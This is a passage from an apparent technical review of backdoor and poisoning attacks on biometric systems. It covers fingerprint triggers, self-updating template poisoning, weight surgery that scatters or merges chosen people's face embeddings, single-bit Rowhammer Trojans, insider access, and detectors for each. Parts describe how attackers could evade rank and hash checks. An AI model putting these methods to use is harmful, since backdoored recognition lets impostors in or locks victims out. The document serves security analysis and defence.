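Poisoning could plausibly teach a fingerprint network to link a trigger to a result, although the success rate could be quite different from that for faces. Nothing in the mechanism of poisoning is specific to faces, and Wenger and colleagues found that physical triggers also worked well on an object recognition network. Dermalog encodes its cutouts with MobileNetV2, a network design that Le Roux and colleagues successfully poisoned as a face liveness detector.

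A system's design may limit the choice of trigger. Dermalog's network receives only the areas around minutiae, so a mark elsewhere on the print would probably never reach it. In UNIFESP's entry, poisoning could change only the final classifier, so the trigger would have to be something the unchanged networks already register.

For contact scanners, the method's weakest premise is that the sensor will record the trigger. The face experiments used sunglasses, stickers and sticky notes, which a camera records along with the face. A contact scanner records the ridges where skin touches its surface, so a ring or a bracelet does not appear in the image.

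Contact images can also contain moisture, dirt and prints left by earlier users, which Orrù and colleagues mention as common causes of poor quality. A trigger on a real finger would have to resemble these traces, which vary from one touch to the next. A fake fingertip gives the attacker more control, but the liveness detector is designed to reject it. If the detector is the target, the material of the fake could in principle act as the trigger, since these models learn to detect differences in material.

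A backdoor that responds to a chosen person would avoid the problem, because the sensor records the ridges of the attacker's own finger. The master key for faces used the attacker's face as the trigger, but it probably depended on a learned comparison step, which a minutiae matcher or a cosine rule does not have.

An attacker could also add the trigger after the sensor. *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* considers a trigger introduced by interfering with the interface of an image sensor, in a system that already contains a backdoored model. The trigger does not have to be visible on the object in front of the sensor. But the attacker would need access to the device's hardware, which a person at a guarded entrance usually would not have.

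### Fingerprints taken with a camera

Contactless systems photograph the finger, often with an ordinary phone. A sticker or a mark on the skin can appear in the image, so the evidence from face recognition is much more relevant. The trigger would still have to remain in the image after cropping. Dermalog's contactless entry uses one network to check the shape of the fingertip and another to classify the image and separate the finger from its background, which might remove anything outside the finger.

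A change of camera could be a bigger problem for the attacker. Dermalog's detector judged at least 95% of images correctly on two iPhones and a Samsung phone, but only 56% on a Huawei phone, where it rejected 93% of live fingers. Orrù and colleagues note that its training data included the sensors on which it did well. *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Generalizability and Explainability* reports a milder effect. Its detectors had an equal error rate below 0.1% on groups of samples held out from existing databases, but 4.14% on a newly captured database.

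If a change of camera can make a detector worse at telling real fingers from fake ones, it may also make the detector worse at recognizing a trigger. A single conspicuous mark might be easier to detect after such a change than the fine texture that separates skin from latex, but only a physical experiment could settle this.

### Fake fingers at LivDet 2025

LivDet 2025 also provides indirect evidence about how fingerprint models respond to deliberately altered images. Orrù and colleagues took images of fake fingers from one scanner and added faint digital patterns meant to make a detector accept them. They calculated the patterns on a substitute network and assumed no knowledge of the entrants' models. Nobody had poisoned those models, so the altered images were adversarial examples. The figures show the shares before and after the change for four of the seven kinds of fake:

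| Fake material | JIIOV accepts | UNIFESP accepts | Dermalog accepts | Dermalog cannot process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latex | 8.4% → 0% | 4.5% → 0.7% | 1.3% → 0.2% | 0% → 70.9% |
| Elmers | 18.6% → 32.7% | 28.2% → 6.1% | 1.1% → 0% | 6.7% → 88.0% |
| GLSpro | 58.7% → 71.9% | 29.7% → 3.4% | 51.7% → 0% | 19.1% → 33.1% |
| Prolastix | 30.6% → 78.1% | 26.8% → 1.2% | 23.9% → 0% | 17.4% → 35.3% |

The patterns helped fakes made from four of the seven materials against JIIOV's detector. They did not help against the other two systems, and sometimes made the fakes less successful. Dermalog's software often failed to extract any features from the altered images, which the organisers count as an immediate rejection. An image carrying a backdoor trigger could be rejected in the same way, much as the face triggers of Le Roux and colleagues often failed before they reached the poisoned extractor.

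Orrù and colleagues attribute the differences to the design of the networks. Shared training data probably doesn't explain them, because UNIFESP and JIIOV had both used the LivDet 2015 collection, and the organisers trained their substitute on it too. The results for latex fakes made by a newer method look unreliable, because they are all identical before and after the change in all three systems.

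These results provide little evidence about the sensor, because the organisers altered image files rather than making new fake fingers. They cite a 2023 study by Casula and others on realistic fingerprint attacks for the possibility of physical versions. If a finely altered fake keeps its effect through moulding and scanning, some artificial patterns can survive a contact sensor. That would support the fourth premise for fake fingers, but not for real ones.

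The ordinary fakes in the competition raise a different doubt about backdoors, which is whether an attacker would need one. In the part that combined liveness detection with matching, the results were:

| Entry | Fakes accepted as live | Fakes accepted as the enrolled user | Genuine attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Dermalog | 96.2% | 50.7% | 18.8% |
| JIIOV | 27.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% |

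UNIFESP's 0.2% means little, because the system refused nearly everyone. Dermalog's 96.2% may be largely due to calibration. In another part of the competition, its detector accepted only 1% to 3% of fakes made in the traditional way, with the help of the finger's owner. It still accepted 40% to 58% of those made with ScreenSpoof, which builds the mould from a photograph of the trace a finger leaves on a smartphone screen.

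If a detector without a backdoor already accepts half the fakes made from some material, adding a backdoor helps an attacker less. The competition had only three entries for contact scanners, so it does not show how common such weak detectors are in commercial use.

### Templates that update themselves

The closest attack that researchers have demonstrated on fingerprints changes a user's stored template rather than the model, by exploiting the updates that keep the template current. In *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) showed on a simple face verification system that an attacker could use these updates to impersonate a user or lock the user out. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) extended the attack to systems with several templates per user and to other matchers.

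A number line shows how it works. Put Ana at 0 and the attacker at 6, and let the system accept any sample within 4 of her template. It has four enrolled samples, all at 0, and uses their average as the template. After each successful login it adds the new sample and recalculates the average. The attacker cannot log in as themselves, since 6 is too far away, but can disguise themselves to produce a sample at 4, just inside the limit:

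| | Attacker's sample | New template | Distance to Ana | Distance to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | – | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First login | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.20 |
| Second login | 4.80 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 4.53 |
| Third login | 5.47 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 3.96 |

On the line itself, the template moves from T0 to T3:

```
Ana                                             attacker
0-------1-------2-------3-------4-------5-------6
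T0    T1    T2  T3
```

After three disguised logins, the system accepts the attacker without a disguise. It also still accepts Ana, so she has no reason to complain. Enrolling more samples slows the drift. With ten samples at 0 instead of four, the first disguised login would move the template by only 0.36.

Other rules for storing and comparing samples change the outcome. If the system discarded its oldest samples, it would gradually lose Ana's own and start to reject her. If it compared a new sample with the closest stored one instead of the average, a single disguised login at 4 would be enough, because the attacker at 6 is only 2 away from that sample.

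### Template poisoning on faces

*Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, tested this attack on modern face recognition networks. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and physical access to the camera, but does not know the stored template. As a disguise, the attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern and redesigns them for each login. The first pair shifts the embedding of the attacker's face close to the victim's, and later pairs let it move back towards that of the attacker's undisguised face.

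The attacker also has to guess how far each step can go without a rejection. Lovisotto and colleagues estimated this from ten other pairs of people, and the system accepted at least 79% of the samples chosen with that estimate. They then ran the attack on 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, with ten enrolled pictures per victim. They counted it as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. These are the ranges across three networks when the attacker knew the network:

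| Comparison with | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Closest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A boundary fitted around the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Lovisotto and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts. The first two rows differ as expected from the number line. The victims' false rejection rate hardly changed, whereas in earlier work by Biggio and others, where the system discarded old samples, it passed 90% after ten planted samples.

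The attack's success rate fell to about 15% when the attacker designed the glasses on a different network from the one in use, ranging from 5% to 30% across combinations. In most failures, the attacker never produced a sample the system would accept. Even these figures may overstate the attack's success, because Lovisotto and colleagues still tuned the estimate of acceptable steps on the target system.

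Lovisotto and colleagues also ran their experiments digitally, adding the glasses to existing photographs. They acknowledge that this attack needs finer control over the embedding than simple impersonation does. Their match thresholds were also lenient, with equal error rates between 0.9% and 3.0%. A system that met NIST's stricter requirements would accept a smaller region around each template, so the attacker would probably need more, smaller steps.

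### Catching the drift

Earlier researchers proposed that operators reject updates that move a template too far too quickly. Lovisotto and colleagues object that this would also block legitimate changes. When a user grows a beard, for instance, the new pictures form a separate cluster some distance from the old template.

The detector uses the direction of updates instead of their distance. The attacker's samples all pull the template towards one particular face, while ordinary variation should be more scattered. If c is the centre of the template and x₁ and x₂ are two consecutive updates, the detector calculates the cosine of the angle between c − x₁ and c − x₂. For example, if c is (0, 0), two poisoned updates at (3, 1) and (4, 1) lie in nearly the same direction and give a cosine of 0.997. Two genuine updates at (1, −2) and (−2, −1) give a cosine of 0.

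Lovisotto and colleagues compared poisoned sequences with more than a million legitimate updates. The detector's equal error rate was 5.4% to 7.9% overall, depending on the network, but 11% to 15% for users who put on glasses, because glasses, like poisoning, shift the embedding in a consistent direction. The detector caught over 99% of the attacks at the second planted sample, at which point the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures.

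That result applies to a system that uses the average of the stored samples. In a system that compares with the closest sample, the first planted sample already succeeded in 38% to 61% of cases, so a detector that needs two samples would come too late in those cases. The test sequences also contained only the attacker's samples. Ana would normally log in between two of the attacker's visits, which would break up the consistent pairs, so a real detector might have to compare updates over a longer period.

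### Template poisoning on fingerprints

Fingerprint templates can drift as well. Apple's Touch ID updated its fingerprint templates, according to 2017 Apple documentation cited by Lovisotto and colleagues. In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) present what they describe as the first attack of this kind on self-updating fingerprint authentication. The method makes small linear changes to the minutiae in the victim's template and submits the results as new samples. Each sample is close enough for the system to accept it and add it to the template, which gradually moves away from the real finger.

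The reported harm from LOPA is to the victim. The genuine acceptance rate, the share of attempts by rightful users that the system accepts, fell by 42.86% on average, and the number of matching minutiae also fell. Xue and colleagues describe the templates as unusable and report that the system wrongly rejected the target fingers, but they do not report that it accepted an attacker. There is no obvious reason why it would, since shifting Ana's minutiae moves her template away from her own fingerprint without adding anyone else's minutiae to it.

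LOPA is therefore evidence that an attacker can lock people out of a fingerprint system, but not that they can break in. The attack also requires the victim's template, which is much harder to obtain than a photograph of a face. However, because the attack works on minutiae, a matcher with no learned part is not immune to it, even though it has no training to poison.

To gain access by poisoning, an attacker would need a fingerprint equivalent of the patterned glasses. This might be a series of fake fingertips, each with ridges slightly closer to the attacker's, and every one would have to pass the liveness detector. Someone who can make such fakes can presumably also copy Ana's finger and log in directly, but poisoning would let them keep logging in with their own bare finger.

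Neither attack corrupts the recognition model, because both change only the stored template. One test by Lovisotto and colleagues complicates this slightly, because the system refits a boundary around the stored samples when they change. But that boundary belongs to one user's account, and the shared network stays the same.

Lovisotto and colleagues nevertheless call their result a "biometric backdoor", since it gives the attacker a lasting, hidden way in. Enrolling Ana again and deleting her old samples removes the poisoned template, but it does not remove a backdoor in the model itself, so the trigger for such a backdoor also works on her new template.

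## Planting a backdoor by editing a finished model

A finished neural network is a file of numbers, and someone who can change those numbers can plant a backdoor without access to its training data. For face recognition, the most effective method in the research below needs only pictures of the people it targets and a short calculation. It makes the system fail to recognise a chosen person or mistake two chosen people for the same person. Nobody has to wear a sticker or sunglasses to trigger it.

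### Searching by trial and error

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, took the idea from rootkits, programs that an intruder hides on a computer to keep access to it. Their attacker has broken into the computer that runs the recognition system and wants the model to accept the attacker's face as that of one particular user. The attacker picks a small random set of weights in one layer, adds random amounts to them and tests the altered model on a collection of pictures. After several tries, the attacker keeps the version that most often mistakes the attacker for the user, as long as accuracy on everyone else has fallen by less than 1.5 percentage points. The attacker then repeats the process from that version with other weights.

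They tried this on ResNet-50, a common network design with 50 layers, using 500 enrolled people and 150 impostor-user pairs. Each search ran for 300 to 400 rounds, and about 200 rounds took 12 to 18 hours. For 38% of the pairs, the search produced a model that accepted more than 15% of the impostor's pictures. For 15% of the pairs, the model accepted at least 40% of them, and a few models accepted 75%.

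Most of the searches therefore failed even by a lenient standard. The unaltered system was also weak, judging only 88.7% of pictures correctly. The experiment is important mainly as an early demonstration that an attacker can plant a face recognition backdoor after training.

### Scattering one person's pictures

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) used geometry instead of a search. Their method, weight surgery, relies on the tight clusters of feature vectors that a good extractor produces. Seen from the origin, one person's cluster is a narrow cone around that person's average direction, and two pictures of the person match because their feature vectors share this direction.

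Weight surgery removes it. If u is the average direction, written as an arrow of length 1, the edited model turns each embedding x into

P(x) = x − (x · u) u

This operation is a projection. It deletes the part of the embedding that points along u and keeps the rest.

Suppose that Gina is on a police watchlist and her average direction is the third axis, (0, 0, 1). The projection then simply deletes the third coordinate. Hugo is a passer-by whose pictures point in quite a different direction:

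| Person | Two embeddings before | Similarity | The same two after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995) | 0.98 | (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) | −1 |
| Hugo | (0.995, 0, 0.1) and (0.975, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.98 | (0.995, 0) and (0.975, 0.2) | 0.98 |

On a globe, Gina's two pictures lie on either side of the north pole and Hugo's lie near the equator. Flattening the globe from above puts Gina's pictures on opposite sides of the centre but hardly changes the directions of Hugo's.

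Zehavi and colleagues derive a formula that covers both cases. If two embeddings of length 1 have the same height h above the equator, then

1 − new similarity = (1 − old similarity) / (1 − h²)

Gina's pictures have a height of 0.995, so the difference between 1 and their similarity grows about a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. Hugo's pictures have a height of 0.1, so this difference grows by only 1%.

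Real embeddings have far more dimensions, which helps the attacker. With 512 dimensions, h² averages 1/512 for a random stranger, so a similarity of 0.6 between two pictures of that stranger would fall only to about 0.599. What remains of Gina's embeddings would point in more or less random directions, which are nearly at right angles in such a space. The similarities between her pictures would therefore usually be close to 0, rather than the −1 in the example, where her pictures were placed exactly opposite each other. A similarity near 0 is still low enough for the system to treat each picture of Gina as a different stranger.

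### Merging two people

To make two people match, the attacker projects along the difference between their average directions. Let Ana's be (0.71, 0, 0.71) and the attacker's be (0.71, 0, −0.71). These are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Their difference is (0, 0, 1.42), which again lies along the third axis. After the projection deletes the third coordinate, both people are at (0.71, 0) and their similarity is 1. A customer at (0, 1, 0) is still at right angles to both.

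The merged group is less compact than either person's pictures were before. If the two people start at right angles and the pictures of each have an average similarity of s, then in a space with many dimensions the projection changes it to about

s / (2 − s)

This applies to two pictures of Ana and to a picture of Ana paired with one of the attacker. A similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.82, which may still be enough for a match, but 0.6 becomes 0.43. Zehavi and colleagues can raise these similarities again by stretching the embedding space along the direction the two people now share, but more stretching also distorts other people's embeddings more.

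Merging does not let the attacker match everyone. Merging the attacker with n customers would require the projection to remove n directions, so an extractor with 512 dimensions would run out of directions before n reached 512. Its ordinary accuracy would fall sharply much earlier. The attacker would also need pictures of every customer.

The attack should work best if Ana enrols after the edit or the operator recalculates the stored templates. If the operator keeps the templates from the old model, Ana's is still (0.71, 0, 0.71), while the attacker's new embedding points along (1, 0, 0), so their similarity is 0.71 instead of 1. Zehavi and colleagues tested only pairs in which both pictures went through the edited model.

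### What the attacker needs

The last layer of an extractor is usually a matrix W, which multiplies the output of the layer before it. A projection is also a matrix, P, so the attacker can replace W with the product PW, which has the same size. The edited model has no extra layer and needs no extra computation. Companies often take a public model and retrain only its last layer on their own pictures, so a last layer that differs from the public version would not look suspicious.

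Zehavi and colleagues restrict their attacker to changing this layer after training. The attacker knows the model's weights but not the match threshold, has no control over the training data, and has pictures only of the targets. The attacker does no training and does not need to know whom the operator will enrol, which makes weight surgery suitable for open-set recognition.

It is less clear how many pictures of each target the attacker needs. Zehavi and colleagues calculated each person's average direction from 90% of the available pictures and tested the result on the remaining 10%, so they did not show that a few pictures are enough. A rough calculation suggests that a few might be enough, at least for scattering. If pictures of Gina have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another and otherwise differ at random, an average based on five pictures would reduce the similarity of new ones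 to about 0.16. Five similar photographs from one occasion would give a poorer average.

The trigger is the person's natural face, so a border officer cannot remove it by asking the traveller to take off sunglasses. The attacker calculates the direction from ordinary photographs. Because the extractor was trained to place every new photograph of that person near the same direction, the backdoor also responds to pictures taken years later.

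This should also help the attacker in a complete system. The liveness detector stopped most of the patches Le Roux and colleagues tested, but here it would receive a live face with nothing added. Zehavi and colleagues tested only the extractor, using existing photographs, so nobody has confirmed this with a camera and a liveness detector.

Scattering would let Gina walk unrecognized past a camera that compares faces with a watchlist, and would stop the police from linking pictures of her from different streets. In a bank's login system, it would lock her out of her own account. Merging would let a traveller use another person's passport.

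### Results on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested two versions of FaceNet, a well-known extractor, which had learned from different collections of pictures. LFW is a standard test set of 6,000 pairs of pictures, half of them showing the same person. SLLFW replaces its pairs of different people with pairs who look alike. Each row gives averages over 100 attacks of each kind on randomly chosen people:

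| Training pictures, test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after scattering | Scattering success | Accuracy after merging | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

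They also scattered the pictures of ten celebrities, one celebrity at a time. The model then failed to match two pictures of the same celebrity in 97.02% to 98.31% of cases. After they merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, the model matched pictures of the two as the same person in 98.47% of cases. That was the highest figure among four hand-picked pairs, so the table better shows what an attacker could expect. In most tests with a single backdoor, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points, and it never fell by more than 0.19.

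The backdoor clearly caused the scattering results. The unedited VGGFace2 version got 0.65% of the LFW pairs wrong. Even if every error was a failure to match two photos of the same person, it missed only 1.3% of genuine pairs, while the backdoored version missed about 97% for the scattered people.

Merging is more sensitive to the match threshold. Zehavi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on each test set, and the set of look-alike pairs needed a stricter one. Because merged pictures are more spread out, more of them failed to match at that threshold. A bank that met NIST's limit of one false acceptance in 10,000 would probably need a stricter threshold too, which should make merging less effective and scattering more effective. The test sets are too small to check that limit, since each has only 3,000 pairs of different people. The edit could therefore have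 raised the false acceptance rate above one in 10,000 while barely changing the accuracy figures.

Zehavi and colleagues also report how often the two merged people match each other, but not how often each still matches their own pictures. If the merge raises the false rejection rate for Ana, the victim, she may complain, and the operator may investigate.

One model can hold several of these backdoors. Zehavi and colleagues edited a single model to scatter all ten celebrities, one after another, and each backdoor's success rate changed by at most about one percentage point. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Attackers who did not know about each other could edit the same model without undoing each other's work.

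Accuracy falls as the number of targets rises. In *WIP*, an unpublished working draft, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) found that merging 40 pairs of people reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%, which an operator would soon notice. Scattering 40 people reduced it by only about three percentage points, but with too many targets, the model began to recognise some of the scattered people again. Weight surgery is therefore best suited to targeting a few chosen people.

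### Checking for weight surgery

The simplest test is to check the rank of the last matrix, which is the number of independent directions its output can take. Training almost always produces a matrix of full rank (512 for FaceNet), and each projection lowers the rank by one. An inspector can calculate the rank from the weights alone. However, Zehavi and colleagues found that an attacker can evade this check, so full rank does not prove that the model is unedited.

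Some extractors may resist the attack because of how they arrange their embeddings. Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that the embeddings of several leading systems lie approximately in a space with fewer dimensions than the embedding has numbers, and that weight surgery works less well on these systems. This is probably because random directions are less reliably at right angles in fewer dimensions. The similarity of two random directions typically differs from 0 by about 0.04 in 512 dimensions and about 0.22 in 20 dimensions, so more of Gina's scattered pictures would match by chance in the smaller space.

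Bowditch and colleagues still call this a weak defence, because they propose a way for the attacker to overcome it. Their work suggests that the success rates for FaceNet may not apply to every extractor.

Khan and colleagues look for a disagreement between two layers of the same model. Weight surgery changes only the last layer, so the outputs of earlier layers still distinguish Ana from the attacker. Their detector first measures the usual distances at both layers, using 64 pairs of pictures of the same person and 64 of different people. It then gives each new pair a score at each layer:

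score = p(different) / (p(same) + p(different))

Here p(same) and p(different) measure how typical the distance between the two pictures is for each kind of pair. A score near 1 means the pictures probably show different people. If Ana and the attacker score 0.98 at the earlier layer but 0.04 at the last one, the difference is 0.94 and the detector raises an alarm. The operator does not need an unedited copy of the model for comparison.

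Khan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 FaceNet models with one merged pair each and 1,000 with four scattered people each. When they set it to raise a false alarm on one in 1,000 ordinary pairs, it caught 95.6% of the merged pairs and 92.0% of the scattered ones. At one false alarm in 10,000, it caught 92.5% of the merged pairs.

At these rates, the detector is much more practical for checking passports than for searching crowds, because false alarms increase with the number of comparisons. A border gate that compares each traveller with one passport would raise one false alarm per 1,000 travellers at the first setting. A camera that compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people would raise about ten false alarms per passer-by at that setting, and about one at the stricter setting if the rates for merged pairs apply.

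The detector also works less well when the merged people look alike, because the earlier layer may not separate them clearly either. An attacker who also changed the earlier layers might defeat it. Evading the rank check should not be enough to fool the detector, because it does not use the rank of the matrix, but Khan and colleagues do not report testing this.

Operators can also check whether a model file has changed. Dumford and Scheirer suggest comparing its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the hash of a known good copy. They add that an intruder with enough control over the computer could make the check read the original file instead of the altered one. Khan and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work when a third party has retrained the last layer, because the new file has no earlier version to match. A matching hash can show that the file is the one the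 supplier delivered, but that file may already contain a backdoor.

### Changing one bit in memory

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, changed the copy of the model in the computer's memory rather than the file. Their attack, OneFlip, uses Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that it disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. According to Li and colleagues, earlier backdoors of this kind required flipping tens or even hundreds of bits, which is very hard.

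Flipping one bit can be enough to plant a backdoor because it can greatly change a weight. A typical weight takes up 32 bits, and eight of them set its order of magnitude. Flipping one of those eight can turn a weight of 0.05 into 0.8. The attacker chooses a weight whose change barely affects ordinary inputs, then calculates a trigger that makes the network rely heavily on that weight.

OneFlip's success rate averaged 99.6%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% on quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits.

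None of these tests involved face recognition. The OneFlip tests used two collections of small everyday images, a collection of traffic signs, and ImageNet, a large general collection. In each test, the model chose from a fixed list of categories. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* gives a hypothetical example of a face recognition system that mistakes anyone wearing a certain kind of glasses for the company's chief executive. It is unknown whether flipping one bit could move an open-set extractor's embeddings far enough to cause such a mistake.

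The attacker must know the model's weights and run a program on the same physical machine. The paper concludes that the practical risk is low because many companies keep their models secret and sharing a machine with the target can be hard. Qiang Zeng, who led the research, later told SecurityWeek that the risk was high if the attacker had moderate resources and knowledge. He argued that many companies use public models and that cloud customers often share hardware. The two assessments differ mainly on how often the conditions hold. Neither condition would hold for a bank that trained its own extractor and runs it on its own servers, but both might hold for a small firm that runs a public face model on a shared cloud machine.

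Even then, the right bit may not flip. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, point out that only a small share of memory cells are vulnerable and that their positions differ from chip to chip. Hammering also flips other bits, which can damage the model or weaken the backdoor. A success rate measured on one chip may therefore not hold on another. Roy and colleagues have a reason to stress this weakness because they are promoting a rival attack, but the problem affects any attack that depends on one particular bit.

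A hash of the model file would not reveal OneFlip, because the attack leaves the file on disk unchanged. Reloading the model from that file should therefore remove the backdoor. Weight surgery survives a restart because it changes the file.

### Whether voices and fingerprints meet the same conditions

The mathematics of weight surgery is not specific to faces. It requires an extractor that ends in a matrix and a comparison that depends on the direction of the embeddings. Each person's samples must also form a fairly narrow cone, with the cones of different people almost at right angles. Zehavi and colleagues define their backdoors for any open-set system of this kind, but their recognition tests use faces, and the work of Bowditch and Khan also concerns faces.

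Many voice extractors meet the second condition, since they compare embeddings by cosine similarity. Whether the last step is a plain matrix depends on the design. The cones are more doubtful, because the voice models in the studies above separate speakers much less sharply than a good face extractor separates faces. Under the merging formula, a similarity of 0.6 between two recordings of one speaker would drop to 0.43 unless the attacker also stretched the space, and stretching would do more harm where speakers are already close together.

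Scattering a voice might also fail if the person's embeddings are still related after the projection removes their average direction. If Ana always calls from the same phone in the same room, her recordings may share traces of both. Some of this similarity could survive the projection, particularly if the attacker calculated her average direction from recordings made elsewhere.

Only fingerprint systems that produce an embedding could meet the conditions, since a conventional minutiae matcher has no such matrix to edit. A fixed-length embedding like DeepPrint's is a plausible target, but the attacker would need prints of the target's finger, which are much harder to collect than photographs of a face. Each finger also has its own ridge pattern and so presumably its own cone. An edit that scatters the embeddings of Ana's right index finger would probably leave her left one usable, and she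 could enrol that instead.

Weight surgery needs no training, so testing it on a voice or fingerprint extractor would take little computation. With a few dozen samples per person, a researcher could remove one person's average direction and count how many pairs still match.

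## Who has the access an attacker needs, and why insiders are hard to exclude

Weight surgery takes only a short calculation, so the attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the model file and getting an operator to use the edited version. The other backdoors require access to the training data, the training program or the enrolment desk. Most people with this access build, supply or run the system.

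### Six positions

The table starts with the person who has the least access to the model. The accomplice comes last because that role is separate. An accomplice cannot change the model, but an all-to-one attack fails without one.

| Position | Can alter | Possible attack | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to public data | Some examples in a collection that others download | Data poisoning, often without control of the labels | Developers who use the collection, and enough altered examples in it |
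| Data supplier or labeller | Many examples and their labels | All-to-one backdoor, or a poisoned face detector or liveness detector | Altered examples that pass review, and usually an accomplice |
| Engineer or contractor who trains the model | Data, labels, training program and loss | All of the above, and a master key backdoor if the system learns its comparison step | An operator who accepts the finished model |
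| Publisher of a pretrained model | Every weight in a model that others build on | Any trained backdoor, or weight surgery | Operators who adopt the model, and a backdoor that survives their further training |
| Person who can replace deployed weights | The model in use | Weight surgery, or a swap for a poisoned model | Pictures of the targets, and a way past any check on the file |
| Accomplice at enrolment | Only their own reference sample | The enrolment half of an all-to-one attack | A backdoored model, and a trigger that passes the liveness check |

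NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) also classifies attackers by what they control. For backdoors, this can be the training data, the labels, the source code of the training program, the finished model or the inputs at the time of use. According to the taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, since the attacker has to plant a trigger and then present it. Weight surgery does not fit that description, because it leaves the training data unchanged and the altered model responds to an ordinary face. In NIST's terms, it is model poisoning.

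Controlling the later inputs is easy in biometrics, because anyone who can use the login screen can put their face in front of the camera. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and considers an insider who has access to the training pictures but not to the labels or the model. That access is enough for the paper's clean-label attack on models that choose among known people. It is much less promising against an open-set extractor, where a patch that worked every time with changed labels never succeeded more than 8% of the time with correct ones. Someone who can only contribute pictures is therefore a more credible threat to an office badge system than to a bank's extractor.

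Unlike data suppliers, engineers and contractors who run the training can also label pairs of pictures, not just single pictures. The master key backdoor for faces requires labeling pairs.

Publishers control every weight in the model they release, but they have to wait for an operator to adopt it and may not know which operator will. The operator's further training can also weaken or remove the backdoor. Replacing the last layer discards any weight surgery, since the edit is in that layer. Retraining doesn't remove every backdoor, though, and NIST mentions "latent" backdoors that researchers designed to survive retraining of the last few layers.

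Enrolling an accomplice is harder at some services than at others. Almost anyone can open a bank account, so a dishonest data supplier might enrol in person. At a company, the accomplice has to be an employee. At a border gate, the reference picture is in a passport, and Zehavi and colleagues note that passports are difficult to forge. Watchlist pictures come from curated government databases. The benefit to the attacker is also limited, because everyone who carries the trigger gets in as the accomplice and has only the accomplice's rights. This is very useful for entering a secure building, but much less useful at a bank, where the accomplice could share a password instead.

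### The argument about insiders

An insider is someone whose ordinary work gives them access to the data, the training, the finished model or enrolment. Chen and colleagues considered one such insider, a dishonest data collector, and argued that compromising a single team member would be enough for an attack.

Insiders need their access to do their jobs, so an employer cannot simply remove it. The alteration an insider makes can be small, and it looks like an ordinary mistake or like fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. Since the model keeps working normally, nothing later prompts anyone to investigate. If all of this is true, an operator cannot keep a dishonest insider out or catch one afterwards.

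### Access that comes with the job

The best-supported part of the argument is that insiders need this access to do their jobs. A labeller must be able to set labels, and an engineer must be able to change the training program. Outsourcing also gives access to people at other companies. Zelenkova and colleagues note that many organisations lack the computing power to train a face model and rent it from cloud services. They also describe a data curator who accepts poisoned pictures from a source that seems trustworthy, and say the curator could be the attacker.

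Le Roux and colleagues showed that a backdoor in any one component can be enough for an attack, so buying each component from a different supplier does not solve the problem. With three suppliers instead of one, three sets of staff could plant a backdoor.

NIST calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. That is a serious obstacle for outsiders, but some insiders already have this control, so NIST's assessment does not rule out insider attacks.

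Most insiders, however, have only part of the access an attack requires. A labeller usually cannot replace the deployed model, and an engineer at a software supplier cannot enrol anyone at a customer's office. Access alone is also not evidence that people are likely to abuse it. Chen and colleagues call insiders the main security threat, but they are describing security in general and give no rate of insider abuse for biometric systems.

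### How small the alteration can be

A few dozen poisoned pictures can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model that chooses among known people. Chen and colleagues needed 57 in a training set of about 600,000, and they give a badge system that recognises employees by face as an example of a target.

Open-set extractors have needed far more altered pictures. Le Roux and colleagues trained theirs on MS1MV2, a public collection of 5.8 million pictures of about 85,000 people, according to *ArcFace* (2018). Their usual poisoning rate of 5% meant altering about 290,000 pictures. On the one extractor they tested at lower rates, the attack still worked at 0.05%, or about 2,900 pictures, but failed at 0.01%, or about 580.

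A reviewer does not have to look at every picture to have a good chance of seeing an altered one. If the poisoning rate is r and the reviewer picks n pictures at random, the chance that at least one of them is altered is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The last column below gives the sample size that raises this chance to 95%:

| Attack | Altered pictures | Poisoning rate | Sample needed |
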